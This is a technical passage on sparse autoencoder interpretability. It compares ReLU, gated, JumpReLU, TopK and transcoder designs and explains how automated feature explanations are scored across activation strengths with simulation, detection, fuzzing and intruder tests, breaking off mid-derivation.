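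Constructed examples can show where a label is inaccurate. Templeton and colleagues first found their code error feature on a misspelt variable name in a Python program. The feature was also active on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, so a label that mentioned only Python would have been too narrow. It was not active on spelling mistakes in English prose, so "typos" would have been wrong. It was active on division by zero and invalid function inputs, so "typos in code" would also have been too narrow. They described the feature as representing a broad variety of errors in code, though they suspected that other features represent other kinds of error.

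To test whether weak activations fail to match the label because the label is poor, one can write a new label from examples across the whole activation range and compare both labels on fresh text. If the new label fits the weak activations better and the strong ones equally well, the old label was probably poor. This inference fails if the new label is so broad that it would fit most text.

A faulty check can make a correct label look wrong, and changing the activation threshold cannot fix the check. For example, the Arabic-script formula counted punctuation shared with other scripts as an error.

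### Setting small values to zero

Weak activations can be removed after training, whatever their cause. Templeton and colleagues found that this can improve precision with little loss in reconstruction quality. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues thought it plausible that removing the many weak activations of ReLU autoencoders could close part of the gap between those autoencoders and their own gated design.

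Removing weak activations adds little reconstruction error, partly because the error is a squared distance. Removing a correct activation of size a adds about a² to the error, provided that the feature's direction has length 1 and does not overlap with the others. Suppose a feature has 900 activations of 1 and 100 activations of 10. The weak ones make up 8% of the sum of squares (900 out of 10,900), compared with the 47% of total activation calculated earlier.

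This calculation assumes that all 900 weak activations are correct, yet removing them increases reconstruction error only slightly. A small increase therefore does not show that the weak activations are noise. Determining whether they are requires comparing them with the label.

### Shrinkage

Newer autoencoders build a threshold into the dictionary itself. Their designers mainly wanted to correct a problem with the penalty that earlier autoencoders used to keep most features off. If each direction has length 1, the quantity that a ReLU autoencoder minimises is

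‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1 + f_2 + …)

The second term is an L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. It penalizes a feature both for being active and for the size of its activation, so the autoencoder can lower its loss by making every activation a little too small, an effect called shrinkage.

The effect is easy to calculate for a single feature with a true strength of s. The autoencoder must choose f to minimise (s − f)² + λf, and the minimum is at

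f = s − λ/2

or at zero if s is less than λ/2. With λ = 2, a strength of 10 becomes 9, a strength of 3 becomes 2, and a strength of 0.8 disappears. Weak activations lose a much larger share of their value than strong ones.

In this simple case, shrinkage does not change the order of the tokens, so a user who tags text with the feature can get the same combinations of precision and recall as before by using lower thresholds. In practice the penalty does further damage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a trained ReLU autoencoder, kept its directions fixed and trained only a correction to the size of its activations. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the reconstruction gap with the gated autoencoder, so they concluded that the gated autoencoder had also learned better directions.

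A ReLU encoder cannot remove false activations without shrinking the real ones. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a feature whose pre-activation is high when the concept is present and low, but not always negative, when it is absent. Lowering the bias enough to remove the false positives reduces every correct activation by the same amount as the bias. In the invented interference example, lowering the bias from −5 to −7 would produce the same tags as a threshold of 2. It would also lower the average activation on the concept from 5 to 3, further below the concept's actual strength of 10.

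### Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders

The gated autoencoder makes two separate calculations for each feature. One decides whether the feature is active, and the other decides how strongly:

f_i(x) = 1[w_gate · x + b_gate > 0] × ReLU(w_mag · x + b_mag)

The expression in square brackets is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer pushes the activation itself towards zero. An extra loss term requires the gate's values to be useful for reconstruction too. On several language models, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that reconstructions from gated autoencoders had about the right length, while those from ReLU autoencoders were too short, and increasingly so as the penalty increased.

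In their standard version, the two calculations use the same direction, up to a scaling factor. The gated encoder is then equivalent to a simpler function called JumpReLU:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

For example, if θ is 2, a pre-activation of 1.9 becomes 0 and one of 2.1 stays at 2.1. The weakest possible activation is therefore just above θ, so the histogram has a gap between 0 and θ.

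In *Jumping Ahead*, each feature has its own θ, which the autoencoder learns during training. The Rajamanoharan and colleagues version replaces the L1 penalty with an L0 penalty, which charges λ for each active feature regardless of its activation. A small change in θ usually has no effect on the loss for a single token, so ordinary training cannot adjust it. But it does change the average loss over many tokens, at a rate of

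(average benefit at θ − λ) × density of pre-activations at θ

The benefit of keeping an activation right at the threshold θ is the resulting improvement in reconstruction. Training estimates this benefit from pre-activations in a narrow band around θ and raises the threshold if the average improvement is less than λ.

This gives a reason to expect less interference in the weak activations that remain. Suppose that a share q of the tokens at the threshold really contain the feature's direction with strength θ, and that the other features fully account for the vector on the remaining tokens. Keeping the activation reduces the squared error by θ² on the first group and increases it by θ² on the second. The average benefit is (2q − 1)θ², and the threshold stops moving when this equals λ:

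q = 1/2 + λ / (2θ²)

So q is always above one half. With λ = 2 and θ = 3, it is 61%. The calculation is idealised, but it shows how the penalty can remove activations that are mostly noise.

A learned threshold does not prevent every mismatch between weak activations and the label, because it depends on whether the direction is present in the model and takes no account of the label. If the direction is weakly present on text about Alcatraz, keeping the activation improves the reconstruction whether or not the label includes Alcatraz. The threshold can therefore be too low for one label and too high for another.

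### TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders

TopK autoencoders set the number of active features directly by keeping the k largest pre-activations on each token and setting the rest to zero, so they need no penalty and avoid shrinkage. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* confirmed the absence of shrinkage by fixing which features were active and searching for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. The best values were higher on average than the encoder's own for ReLU autoencoders, but there was no such bias for TopK.

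TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token, so the effective threshold changes from token to token. A feature may be off on one token because k others are stronger there, yet be active at a lower value on another. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda relaxed this rule in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). For a batch of n tokens, their autoencoder keeps the n × k largest pre-activations across the batch, so some tokens can have more active features than others. They found some tokens with a single active feature and others with more than 80.

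The table below applies each rule to invented pre-activations of five features on two tokens:

| Rule | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | 9, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.4 | 2.5, 1.2, 0.8, 0.3, −1 |
| ReLU | 9, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.4 | 2.5, 1.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0 |
| ReLU with a shrinkage of 1 | 8, 5, 2, 0.5, 0 | 1.5, 0.2, 0, 0, 0 |
| Gated or JumpReLU, θ = 2 | 9, 6, 3, 0, 0 | 2.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 9, 6, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5, 1.2, 0, 0, 0 |
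| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 9, 6, 3, 0, 0 | 2.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK removes a value of 3 from token A but keeps a value of 1.2 on token B. If token B contains only one real feature, TopK fills the second place with the next-largest activation, which may be noise. BatchTopK avoids this in this example, but its result for token B depends on token A. In tagging, a document's label could therefore change with the other documents in the batch.

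Bussmann and colleagues therefore use a fixed threshold after training. They set this threshold, θ, by averaging the smallest activation kept in each of several batches. The autoencoder then works like a JumpReLU with one threshold for the whole dictionary. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this approach, although a common threshold is stricter for features whose activations are generally low.

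Built-in thresholds can remove meaningful values too. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found one feature whose activation rises with a token's position in the text and another whose activation falls. TopK appeared to cut off the lower values of both. Position varies by degree, so the missing values would probably have been correct.

With a ReLU autoencoder, users can choose any threshold above zero afterwards. The other designs have a built-in threshold that users can only raise, unless they go back to the pre-activations.

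### Whether the newer designs have cleaner weak activations

The most direct comparison of TopK and ReLU features comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. It used a program called Neuron to Graph, which explains a feature as a set of short token patterns with gaps. The program built each explanation from up to 16 random activations of the feature, and the researchers tested the explanation on another 16. On GPT-2, the share of new activations that the explanations matched was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK features as for ReLU features.

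The paper calls this share recall because it treats the explanation as a prediction of when the feature is active. For someone who uses the feature to tag text, the share of activations that fit the explanation is closer to precision. The improvement therefore suggests that TopK features have fewer false activations, as the paper concludes. But token patterns can describe only very simple features, and the random activations were not sorted by strength. The paper also reports that many random activations of its features, especially those from GPT-4, still lacked a single clear meaning.

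Human ratings show less difference. Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked experienced raters to judge 342 features from gated and ReLU autoencoders without knowing which design each came from. With "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, the gated features averaged 0.13 higher, with a confidence interval of 0 to 0.26. The raters mainly looked for an explanation of the strongest examples, so the study could easily have missed an improvement among weak activations.

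In their later comparison on Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that randomly chosen JumpReLU, TopK and gated features were about equally easy to interpret. JumpReLU and TopK produced more features active on over 10% of tokens than the gated method did, and these tended to be harder to interpret. They made up fewer than 0.06% of the features in a dictionary of about 131,000. Such features are poor tags for rare concepts even if their label is reasonable. If a concept occurs on 1% of tokens and the feature is active on 10%, precision at a threshold of zero cannot exceed 10%. Bussmann and colleagues did not test interpretability directly but expected their features to be about as interpretable as TopK features.

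A more recent comparison, *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), counted interpretable features after discarding all activations below a threshold. At a threshold of 15, ReLU and gated autoencoders each had over 1,000 such features, and TopK had more than 3,000. Because the count excludes weak activations, it cannot show whether those activations fit their labels better in one design than in another. A fixed threshold can also favour designs that produce larger activations, a problem the paper acknowledges for one of its other comparisons.

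A fair comparison of ReLU and JumpReLU features would need to account for their different cut-offs. The weakest tenth of a ReLU feature's activations may lie just above zero, while the weakest tenth of a JumpReLU feature's activations starts at θ. JumpReLU could therefore look more precise only because it discards more activations. Comparing the two at equal recall would show whether JumpReLU separates the concept better or just applies a stricter threshold.

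## How explanations are written and scored on held-out text

Researchers use language models both to write explanations and to test them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, developed this method at OpenAI for the individual neurons of GPT-2. Paulo and colleagues adapted it to dictionary features in 2024. The procedure has five steps:

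1. Run the language model and the autoencoder over a corpus and store each feature's activations.
2. Choose some of the passages that activate the feature.
3. Give these passages to a language model, the explainer, which writes the explanation.
4. Draw other passages, some that activate the feature and some that do not. These are the held-out text.
5. Give the explanation and the held-out passages to another language model, the scorer, and compare its answers with the real activations.

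### From activations to an explanation

Paulo and colleagues stored activations on 10 million tokens of a public training corpus, RedPajama-v2, but this was too little text for many features. If the explainer is given 40 passages and the test uses another 100, a feature needs at least 140 activating passages. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 30% activated no more than 200 times and 15% never did. On the Pile, which is closer to the data used to train the autoencoder, the two shares fell to 15% and 1%.

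The explainer receives 32-token passages with markers around the active tokens, followed by a list of those tokens' activations. One sample passage in the prompt contains the idiom "over the moon", with activations of 5, 6 and 9 on its three words. A threshold can affect the label even at this stage. A July 2024 blog post by EleutherAI, the research group that built the pipeline, describes an option to mark only tokens whose activation exceeds a chosen fraction of the passage's maximum.

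Under the prompt, the explainer must write a short description, need not mention uninformative examples, and must not list possible explanations. These instructions keep labels readable, but they may also lead the explainer to ignore weak activations that do not fit the main pattern, or to leave out a feature's second meaning.

Other details of the prompt made little difference. The median fuzzing score (defined below), for which guessing gives about 0.5, rose from 0.73 with 10 examples to 0.76 with 40, and was 0.75 with 60. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and a human all wrote explanations with median scores of 0.75 or 0.76, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.70. Those models date from 2024, but in 2026 *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* compared Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini as explainers and again found similar average detection scores, although the most interpretable features differed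 between the two.

Some features have no simple label of this kind. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the texts that activate it share no simple property. "Promotes words about reputation" may be a good explanation of what the feature does but would be a poor tag for documents.

### Top examples and examples from the whole range

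Paulo and colleagues explained the same features from top examples, from random activating examples, and from examples spread across the activation quantiles, to see how the choice affects the label. They tested every explanation on 100 activating passages, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones. The median fuzzing score was 0.73 for explanations from top examples, 0.76 for random examples and 0.77 for quantiles. The median detection scores were 0.72, 0.74 and 0.74, and a test that used only top examples would not have shown these gains.

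These differences are small next to the differences between features. For explanations from top examples, the middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from 0.64 to 0.83. Two of the paper's examples show that the better choice depends on the feature:

| Feature | Examples shown | Explanation, in short | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffer" | Top | Something that separates or protects | 0.80 | 0.74 |
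| "Buffer" | Whole range | Buffers, zones and cushions, but also "buff" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | Top | Food, leftovers, eating and serving | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | Tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The narrow label for the first feature is misleading, though it looks more useful than the broad one. Someone who used the feature to tag documents with "buffers" would also collect articles about the television series *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*. Readers could anticipate this from the broader label. For the food feature, the broad label describes most English text and scores barely better than a guess.

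A researcher could write both explanations for every feature and keep whichever scores better. They would then need to test the chosen explanation on fresh passages, because the higher of two scores tends to be inflated by chance.

### Predicting the feature and detecting the concept

An explanation can be too broad or too narrow. In a well-known example, Leo Gao found a neuron that responds to "stop" in certain phrases while he was working with Bills and colleagues. According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the neuron was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every "stop" still received a high score. EleutherAI uses a version of this example in which a feature is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't".

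In this version, suppose a corpus has a million passages, of which 10,000 contain the word "stop" once each. The word follows "don't" in 300 of them and "won't" in 200, and the feature is active on exactly these 500. The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, because the feature is active on only 5% of the passages that match it. "Stop after don't" is too narrow, because it matches only 60% of the passages where the feature is active.

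Whether we call these shares precision or recall depends on the question. EleutherAI treats the explanation as a prediction of when the feature is active. "The word stop" then has perfect recall and low precision, since it predicts every activation along with 9,500 that do not happen. A user who tags documents asks instead whether the feature detects the concept in the label, and the two terms change places:

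| Share | Explanation predicts feature | Feature detects concept | "The word stop" | "Stop after don't" | "Suspension bridges" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active passages that match the label | Recall | Precision | 100% | 60% | 30% |
| Matching passages on which the feature is active | Precision | Recall | 5% | 100% | 75% |

The last column shows the invented bridge feature from earlier, with a threshold of zero. F1 is the same for both questions because it weights precision and recall equally.

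As a tag for "the word stop", this feature would never be wrong, but it would miss 95% of the passages. Most evaluations cannot detect these misses. As *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out for neurons, they check only whether the explanation matches the inputs with the highest activations, which measures the explanation's recall. For a tagger, the same check measures the tag's precision at a high threshold, but not how many documents the tag misses. An early audit by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), treated the explanation as the predictor and found an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50 even among the highest-scoring explanations from Bills and colleagues.

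### Simulation

In simulation, the scorer reads the explanation and a passage and predicts the feature's activation on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions s and the true activations a:

r = Σ (s_j − s̄)(a_j − ā) / √[ Σ (s_j − s̄)² × Σ (a_j − ā)² ]

The sums run over all tokens j in the test passages, and s̄ and ā are the averages of s and a. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The predictions and activations need not be on the same scale.

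Bills and colleagues applied simulation to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a summary of the study, reports that over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Huang and colleagues report that about 1,700 neurons reached 0.8.

If a feature is rare and always has the same activation when it is on, the formula simplifies to roughly

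r ≈ √(precision × recall)

which gives the same result for both questions. Suppose the scorer follows each explanation literally. Over the whole invented corpus, "the word stop" would score √(0.05 × 1), or 0.22, and "stop after don't" would score √(1 × 0.6), or 0.77. Simulation would therefore penalise the broad explanation heavily.

Explanations are scored on a sample of passages, not the whole corpus, because the scorer has to produce a number for every token. The usual sample is "top and random", which mixes the passages with the highest activations with passages drawn at random. Bills and colleagues' score used five of each. All five top passages contain "stop" after "don't" or "won't", so the broad explanation, "the word stop", predicts them perfectly. The chance that any of the five random passages contains another "stop" is about 5%. The broad explanation scores 1.00 if none of them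 does, and about 0.91 if one does. If three of the top passages contain "don't" and two contain "won't", the narrow explanation scores 0.77 either way, so the ranking is reversed.

Huang and colleagues make the same argument with a neuron that is active only on "2000" and whose explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong about "2001", but text containing "2001" is too rare to appear in a small random sample.

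Top-and-random sampling also leaves out almost everything between the strongest activations and zero. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's weak activations on other landmarks, for example, would rarely appear in such a test. Paulo and colleagues explain that researchers oversample the strongest activations to make scores less noisy at low cost, but acknowledge that this introduces bias.

### Detection

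Paulo and colleagues proposed treating an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier. They argue that features are off so much of the time that a predictor which only gets on and off right could capture most of the variance in activations. For a rare feature, the share it can capture is approximately

(mean non-zero activation)² / (mean of the squared non-zero activations)

For the suspension bridge feature, this comes to 55% if every activation is at the midpoint of its interval. For a feature with 900 activations of 1 and 100 of 10, it is 33%. The argument is therefore weaker for features with a long tail of strong activations, and a yes-or-no score needs an accompanying breakdown by activation strength.

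In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and a set of unmarked passages, five at a time in Paulo and colleagues' version. It answers 1 for each passage that it expects to activate the feature and 0 for the rest. The score is the share of correct answers:

accuracy = (activating passages marked 1 + non-activating passages marked 0) / all passages

EleutherAI's first version used 50 activating and 20 non-activating passages, so it used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random activating passage ranks above a random non-activating one. Its activating passages are the ones with the highest activations, so its detection scores do not cover weak activations. The scorer writes only one digit per passage, so testing examples from every activation decile takes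 little compute, but the method does not require it.

Suppose a detection test for the "stop" feature uses 100 activating passages and 100 random non-activating ones. The explanation "the word stop" matches all 100 activating passages and, on average, about one of the others, so its accuracy is 99.5%. The explanation "stop after don't" matches 60 of the activating passages and none of the others, so its accuracy is 80%. If the non-activating passages all contained "stop" in other phrases, the broad explanation's accuracy would drop to 50%, while the narrow one's would stay at 80%.

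A larger sample would show how often the broad explanation is wrong, but the error would still be easy to miss. About 1% of non-activating passages contain "stop", so a sample of 100 has a 38% chance of including none. Even a correct estimate of 1% can make the problem look small, though it amounts to 9,500 passages in the corpus, compared with the 500 on which the feature is active. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1% of their dataset, which makes random non-activating passages very diverse and unlikely to include near misses.

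The activating half of the test is more informative for tagging. If it contains the same number of passages from each decile, the share that the scorer marks 1 estimates the precision of a tag with a threshold of zero, provided the scorer judges correctly.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing tests individual tokens. The scorer reads the explanation and passages in which markers surround some of the tokens, and it answers 1 if the marked tokens fit the explanation and 0 if they do not. All the passages activate the feature. In some, the markers are on the active tokens, and in the others they are on randomly chosen inactive ones. EleutherAI took seven passages from each decile, marked five correctly and two incorrectly, and used balanced accuracy as the score:

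½ × (share of correct markings accepted + share of incorrect markings rejected)

In "We don't stop for lunch", a correct marking would be on "stop" and an incorrect one might be on "lunch". The explanation "the word stop" classifies both correctly and scores 100%. The explanation "stop after don't" rejects correct markings in passages with "won't", so it accepts only 60% of the correct markings. It also rejects all of the incorrect ones, so its score is the average of 60% and 100%, which is 80%.

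A larger sample would not lower the broad explanation's score, because every passage contains "don't stop" or "won't stop" and a sentence such as "Please stop here" never appears. Fuzzing can catch a different error. If the explanation were "text about meals", the scorer could label the lunch sentence correctly in detection, but fuzzing would show that the feature is active on "stop" instead of "lunch".

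The results for the invented feature, assuming a scorer that makes no mistakes of its own, are:

| Test | "The word stop" | "Stop after don't" |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, whole corpus | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Simulation, five top and five random passages | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Detection, random non-activating passages | 99.5% | 80% |
| Detection, non-activating passages with "stop" | 50% | 80% |
| Fuzzing, random inactive tokens | 100% | 80% |

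The explanation "Stop after don't or won't" would get a perfect score in every row. In three of the five rows, the broad explanation scores as well or nearly as well, although it is wrong for 95% of the passages it matches.

### Searching for near misses

Several methods look for passages that match the explanation but don't activate the feature. In generation scoring, a language model writes passages from the explanation, and the researcher counts how many activate the feature. Most sentences written for "the word stop" would probably not activate it, which would show that the explanation is too broad. But sentences written for "stop after don't" would all activate it, so generation scoring does not reveal that this explanation is too narrow. EleutherAI tried ten passages for each of 300 explanations of GPT-2 features and found that a significant fraction of the explanations did not yield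 activating text. Those explanations may have left out necessary context, or the model may have chosen its sentences poorly.

Near misses can also come from similar features in the same dictionary. If a neighbouring feature responds to "please stop", the passages that activate it are good tests for the label "the word stop". EleutherAI found such neighbours by comparing the features' decoder directions, but considered its results preliminary because two similar features can be active on the same text. A researcher could also edit the context. Changing "don't stop" to "must stop" should switch the feature off, but the label "the word stop" still predicts that it is on. EleutherAI suggested automating such edits but had not tried it.

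Counterexamples can improve an explanation as well as test it. OpenAI raised its scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, measuring the neuron's activations on them and then revising the explanation. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses an AI agent to run this loop, with three refinements per explanation by default. Passages used to revise an explanation no longer count as held-out text, so the final score has to come from other passages.

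### Explanations made of token patterns

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* used token patterns from the Neuron to Graph program as explanations, because measuring precision with GPT-4 simulations was extremely expensive. A computer can check these patterns against a text without using a language model.

The program starts with a passage that activates the feature and cuts it to the shortest ending that keeps at least half the original activation. It then replaces each remaining token with a padding token. If the feature stays active, the program allows any token in that position. Finally, it adds padding at the start to test whether the activation depends on position in the text.

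For the invented feature, the program would shorten "They said they won't stop" to "won't stop", and other passages to "don't stop". With a 60–40 split, 16 random activations would almost certainly include both phrases. If the feature were also active on "don't ever stop", "ever" could become a gap. The resulting explanation is neither too broad nor too narrow, but only because this feature follows a simple rule.

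The paper scores these explanations by precision and recall, treating the pattern as the prediction and the feature's activity as the truth. TopK features had much higher recall than ReLU features but slightly lower precision, at more than 90% of the ReLU value. Used as tags, TopK features might therefore miss slightly more of the pattern's matches.

Both measures depend only on whether the feature is on, so the paper also assigns an activation to each pattern and runs GPT-2 with these values in place of the real ones. In the best case, GPT-2 then predicted text better than a simple baseline that uses only the previous token, but most of what the autoencoder's reconstruction contributed remained unexplained.

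### Costs and agreement

EleutherAI published these estimates in July 2024. The costs are for a million features, and the scoring rows cover five passages per feature:

| Task | Prompt tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the explanation | 963 | 30 | $160 | $3,400 |
| Detection or fuzzing | 778 | 12 | $125 | $2,540 |
| Simulation | 24,075 | 1,598 | $4,700 | $96,000 |

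Simulation costs about 38 times as much as detection or fuzzing with either model. Scoring 200 passages per feature takes 40 times as many calls as scoring five, so scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini would cost about $5,000 for detection and $188,000 for simulation. Testing an explanation thoroughly costs much more than writing it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used the same pipeline on 540 features, at a cost of about $5 for the explanations and $45 for the scores.

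Fuzzing and detection only partly agree with simulation. Paulo and colleagues measured agreement using the Spearman correlation, which compares how two tests rank the same explanations. Across 600 features, the correlation was 0.70 between fuzzing and simulation, 0.44 between detection and simulation, and 0.73 between fuzzing and detection. Fuzzing is closer to simulation because both test explanations on particular tokens. On a set of 100 features, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator raised the correlation with simulation from 0.69 to 0.75 for fuzzing and from 0.31 to 0.38 for detection. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to come from mistakes that weaker models make in simulation.

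In other cases, the tests give different results because they measure different things. One feature, explained as "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", has a fuzzing score of 0.97 but a simulation score of only 0.19. The scorer can easily tell a marked link from other marked text, but it cannot predict which parts of the link activate the feature. This limitation may not matter to a user who wants to find documents with such links.

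An explanation can also score well on fuzzing but poorly on detection, which is a more serious problem for tagging. Another explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The scorer identified "is" as a suitable verb when it was marked, but could not predict which whole passages would activate the feature. Someone who tags documents sees whole passages with no words marked, so the detection score better indicates how well that label would work.

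## Explanation accuracy from the weakest to the strongest activations

Researchers chose the Arabic-script and Golden Gate Bridge features because they had simple meanings. To measure how well labels fit a typical feature, researchers have to sample features at random, divide each one's activations into bands by strength, and test the label in every band. Since 2023, studies of this kind have found that labels fit weak activations less well than strong ones. Most of these studies show the accuracy in each band only as a graph, so the exact size of the drop is hard to determine.

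### Scores by interval and by decile

In an early comparison in 2023, Bricken and colleagues took examples from evenly spaced intervals of each feature's activation range in their one-layer model and judged whether each group fitted the interpretation that the whole range suggested. Examples from the stronger intervals fitted better. One possible reason they gave is that a feature's direction may lie at a slight angle to the one the dictionary should have learned.

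Suppose the feature's direction is 10 degrees away from the intended direction. A concept with strength 10 in the intended direction then has a dot product of 9.8 with the feature's direction. An equally strong unrelated concept, at right angles to the intended direction and on the side the feature leans towards, has a dot product of 1.7. The label would therefore describe the strong activations correctly but not the weak ones.

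In 2024, Templeton and colleagues rated four Claude 3 Sonnet features in detail at different activation strengths, but they did not consider those four representative. They also used automated scoring to compare a larger number of features with neurons.

In July 2024, EleutherAI scored explanations of 350 features by activation decile, using a TopK dictionary of about 132,000 features trained on GPT-2. Detection and fuzzing scores were lower for weak activations, especially in coarser dictionaries. We would expect this if some weak activations come from concepts that don't have their own feature in a small dictionary.

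Paulo and colleagues tested more than 500 features of Gemma 2 9B, using ten passages from each activation decile. Accuracy fell towards the weakest deciles whether the explainer had seen top examples, random examples or examples from every decile. Explanations based on top examples lost accuracy fastest but were the best at rejecting non-activating passages. The paper describes them as having lower sensitivity and higher specificity, using specificity in the medical sense of the share of negatives correctly rejected.

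A label's accuracy within one decile is hard to interpret without its errors on non-activating passages. In detection, accuracy on a decile is simply the share of its passages that the scorer marks 1. A scorer that marked every passage 1 would get 100% in all ten deciles. The chance level for a decile is therefore the share of non-activating passages that the scorer also marks 1. Here are invented results for two labels of the same feature:

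| Passages marked 1 | Narrow label | Broad label |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest decile | 90% | 90% |
| Weakest decile | 50% | 70% |
| Non-activating passages | 5% | 15% |

The broad label is 20 points more accurate in the weakest decile. But passages in that decile match the narrow label ten times as often as non-activating passages do, compared with less than five times for the broad label. Someone who wants a label that covers most of the text that activates the feature would prefer the broad one, but the narrow one is more informative about how weak activations differ from ordinary text.

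With all deciles combined, the explanations had median detection scores of 0.72 to 0.74, clearly above the 0.51 for explanations assigned at random. Features from an autoencoder with random weights had a median of 0.54, so a small part of the score does not depend on training.

Ten passages per decile are enough to estimate average label accuracy over 500 features, but not the accuracy of a single feature's label. If a label fits 70% of a decile, the share it fits among ten random passages has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The label's accuracy could easily appear to drop 20 points between two deciles by chance. Across 500 features, each decile has 5,000 passages, and the standard error would be less than one point if all the passages were independent.

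### Transcoders

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the output of a language model component from that component's input, instead of reconstructing the input. The component is usually an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. A transcoder's features are also off on most tokens, so researchers can explain and score them the same way.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared transcoders with autoencoders trained on the outputs of the same MLPs. They also tested skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output, so the features only have to account for what this path misses. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, received 40 passages per feature, four from each of ten quantiles. The test covered about 500 features per dictionary and used, for each feature,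 five other passages from each quantile and 50 non-activating ones.

The average scores below are for dictionaries with 32 active features per token:

| Model | Features in dictionary | Detection, autoencoder | Detection, skip transcoder | Fuzzing, autoencoder | Fuzzing, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 70.2% | 80.9% | 74.6% | 86.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 72.7% | 83.8% | 78.4% | 89.5% |
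| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 71.7% | 79.4% | 77.2% | 85.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 75.8% | 79.6% | 80.5% | 84.6% |

Accuracy also fell more slowly towards the weak quantiles for both kinds of transcoder than for autoencoders. Broader explanations could have produced the same pattern, but they would have matched more non-activating passages, and the transcoders had a lower false positive rate. The paper concludes that each transcoder feature probably keeps a single meaning over more of its activation range.

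The same explainer and scorer handled both kinds of dictionary, so the difference must come from the features. The transcoder features might be more coherent, or they might just respond more often to particular words, which are easy to describe at any activation strength.

The advantage is also smaller, about four points, on Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the four models. The comparison covers only autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. The 2024 study of Gemma 2 9B found slightly higher scores for autoencoders trained on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output.

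### Tests without explanations

A low score in the weakest decile can mean that the explanation is poor or that the passages share nothing that an explanation could describe. For example, the food feature in the previous section was coherent, but one of its two explanations scored barely better than a guess.

To separate the two, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, removed the explanation from the test. Their main method, intruder detection, has four steps:

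1. Choose a decile at random and draw four passages in which the feature's activation falls in that decile.
2. Add an intruder, a passage that activates other features but not this one.
3. Mark the active tokens in the four passages and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder.
4. Show all five passages to a person or a language model, who has to pick the intruder.

Guessing gives an accuracy of 20%. If a feature scores well on this test but poorly on detection, its explanation is probably at fault. If it scores poorly on both, the passages may have no recognisable pattern, or the pattern may be too subtle for the evaluator.

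Paulo and Belrose trained TopK autoencoders on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, and took the test themselves on 56 features. They mixed the features and hid the deciles so that they would learn less from one question to the next. They picked the intruder correctly 65% of the time overall and 78% in the highest deciles. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven.

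The features usually came out as less interpretable with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the evaluator than with humans, but the two rankings were similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85. The model is therefore unlikely to have relied on patterns that people cannot see. Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 27%, so a weak evaluator can make coherent features look almost random.

Accuracy was up to 20% higher in the strongest decile than in the weakest, but it was significantly above chance even in the weakest. The most interpretable group of features stayed above 75% in the lower deciles. This is partly because the paper grouped features by their average accuracy across all ten deciles, and a feature that does badly in many deciles cannot have a high average.

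Intruder accuracy is not the share of passages that fit a pattern. Suppose a share q of a decile's passages have a pattern in common, and the rest are unrelated to it and to each other. An ideal evaluator recognises the pattern and guesses among the passages that lack it. If m of the four activating passages lack it, the evaluator is right with probability 1/(m + 1). Averaging over m gives

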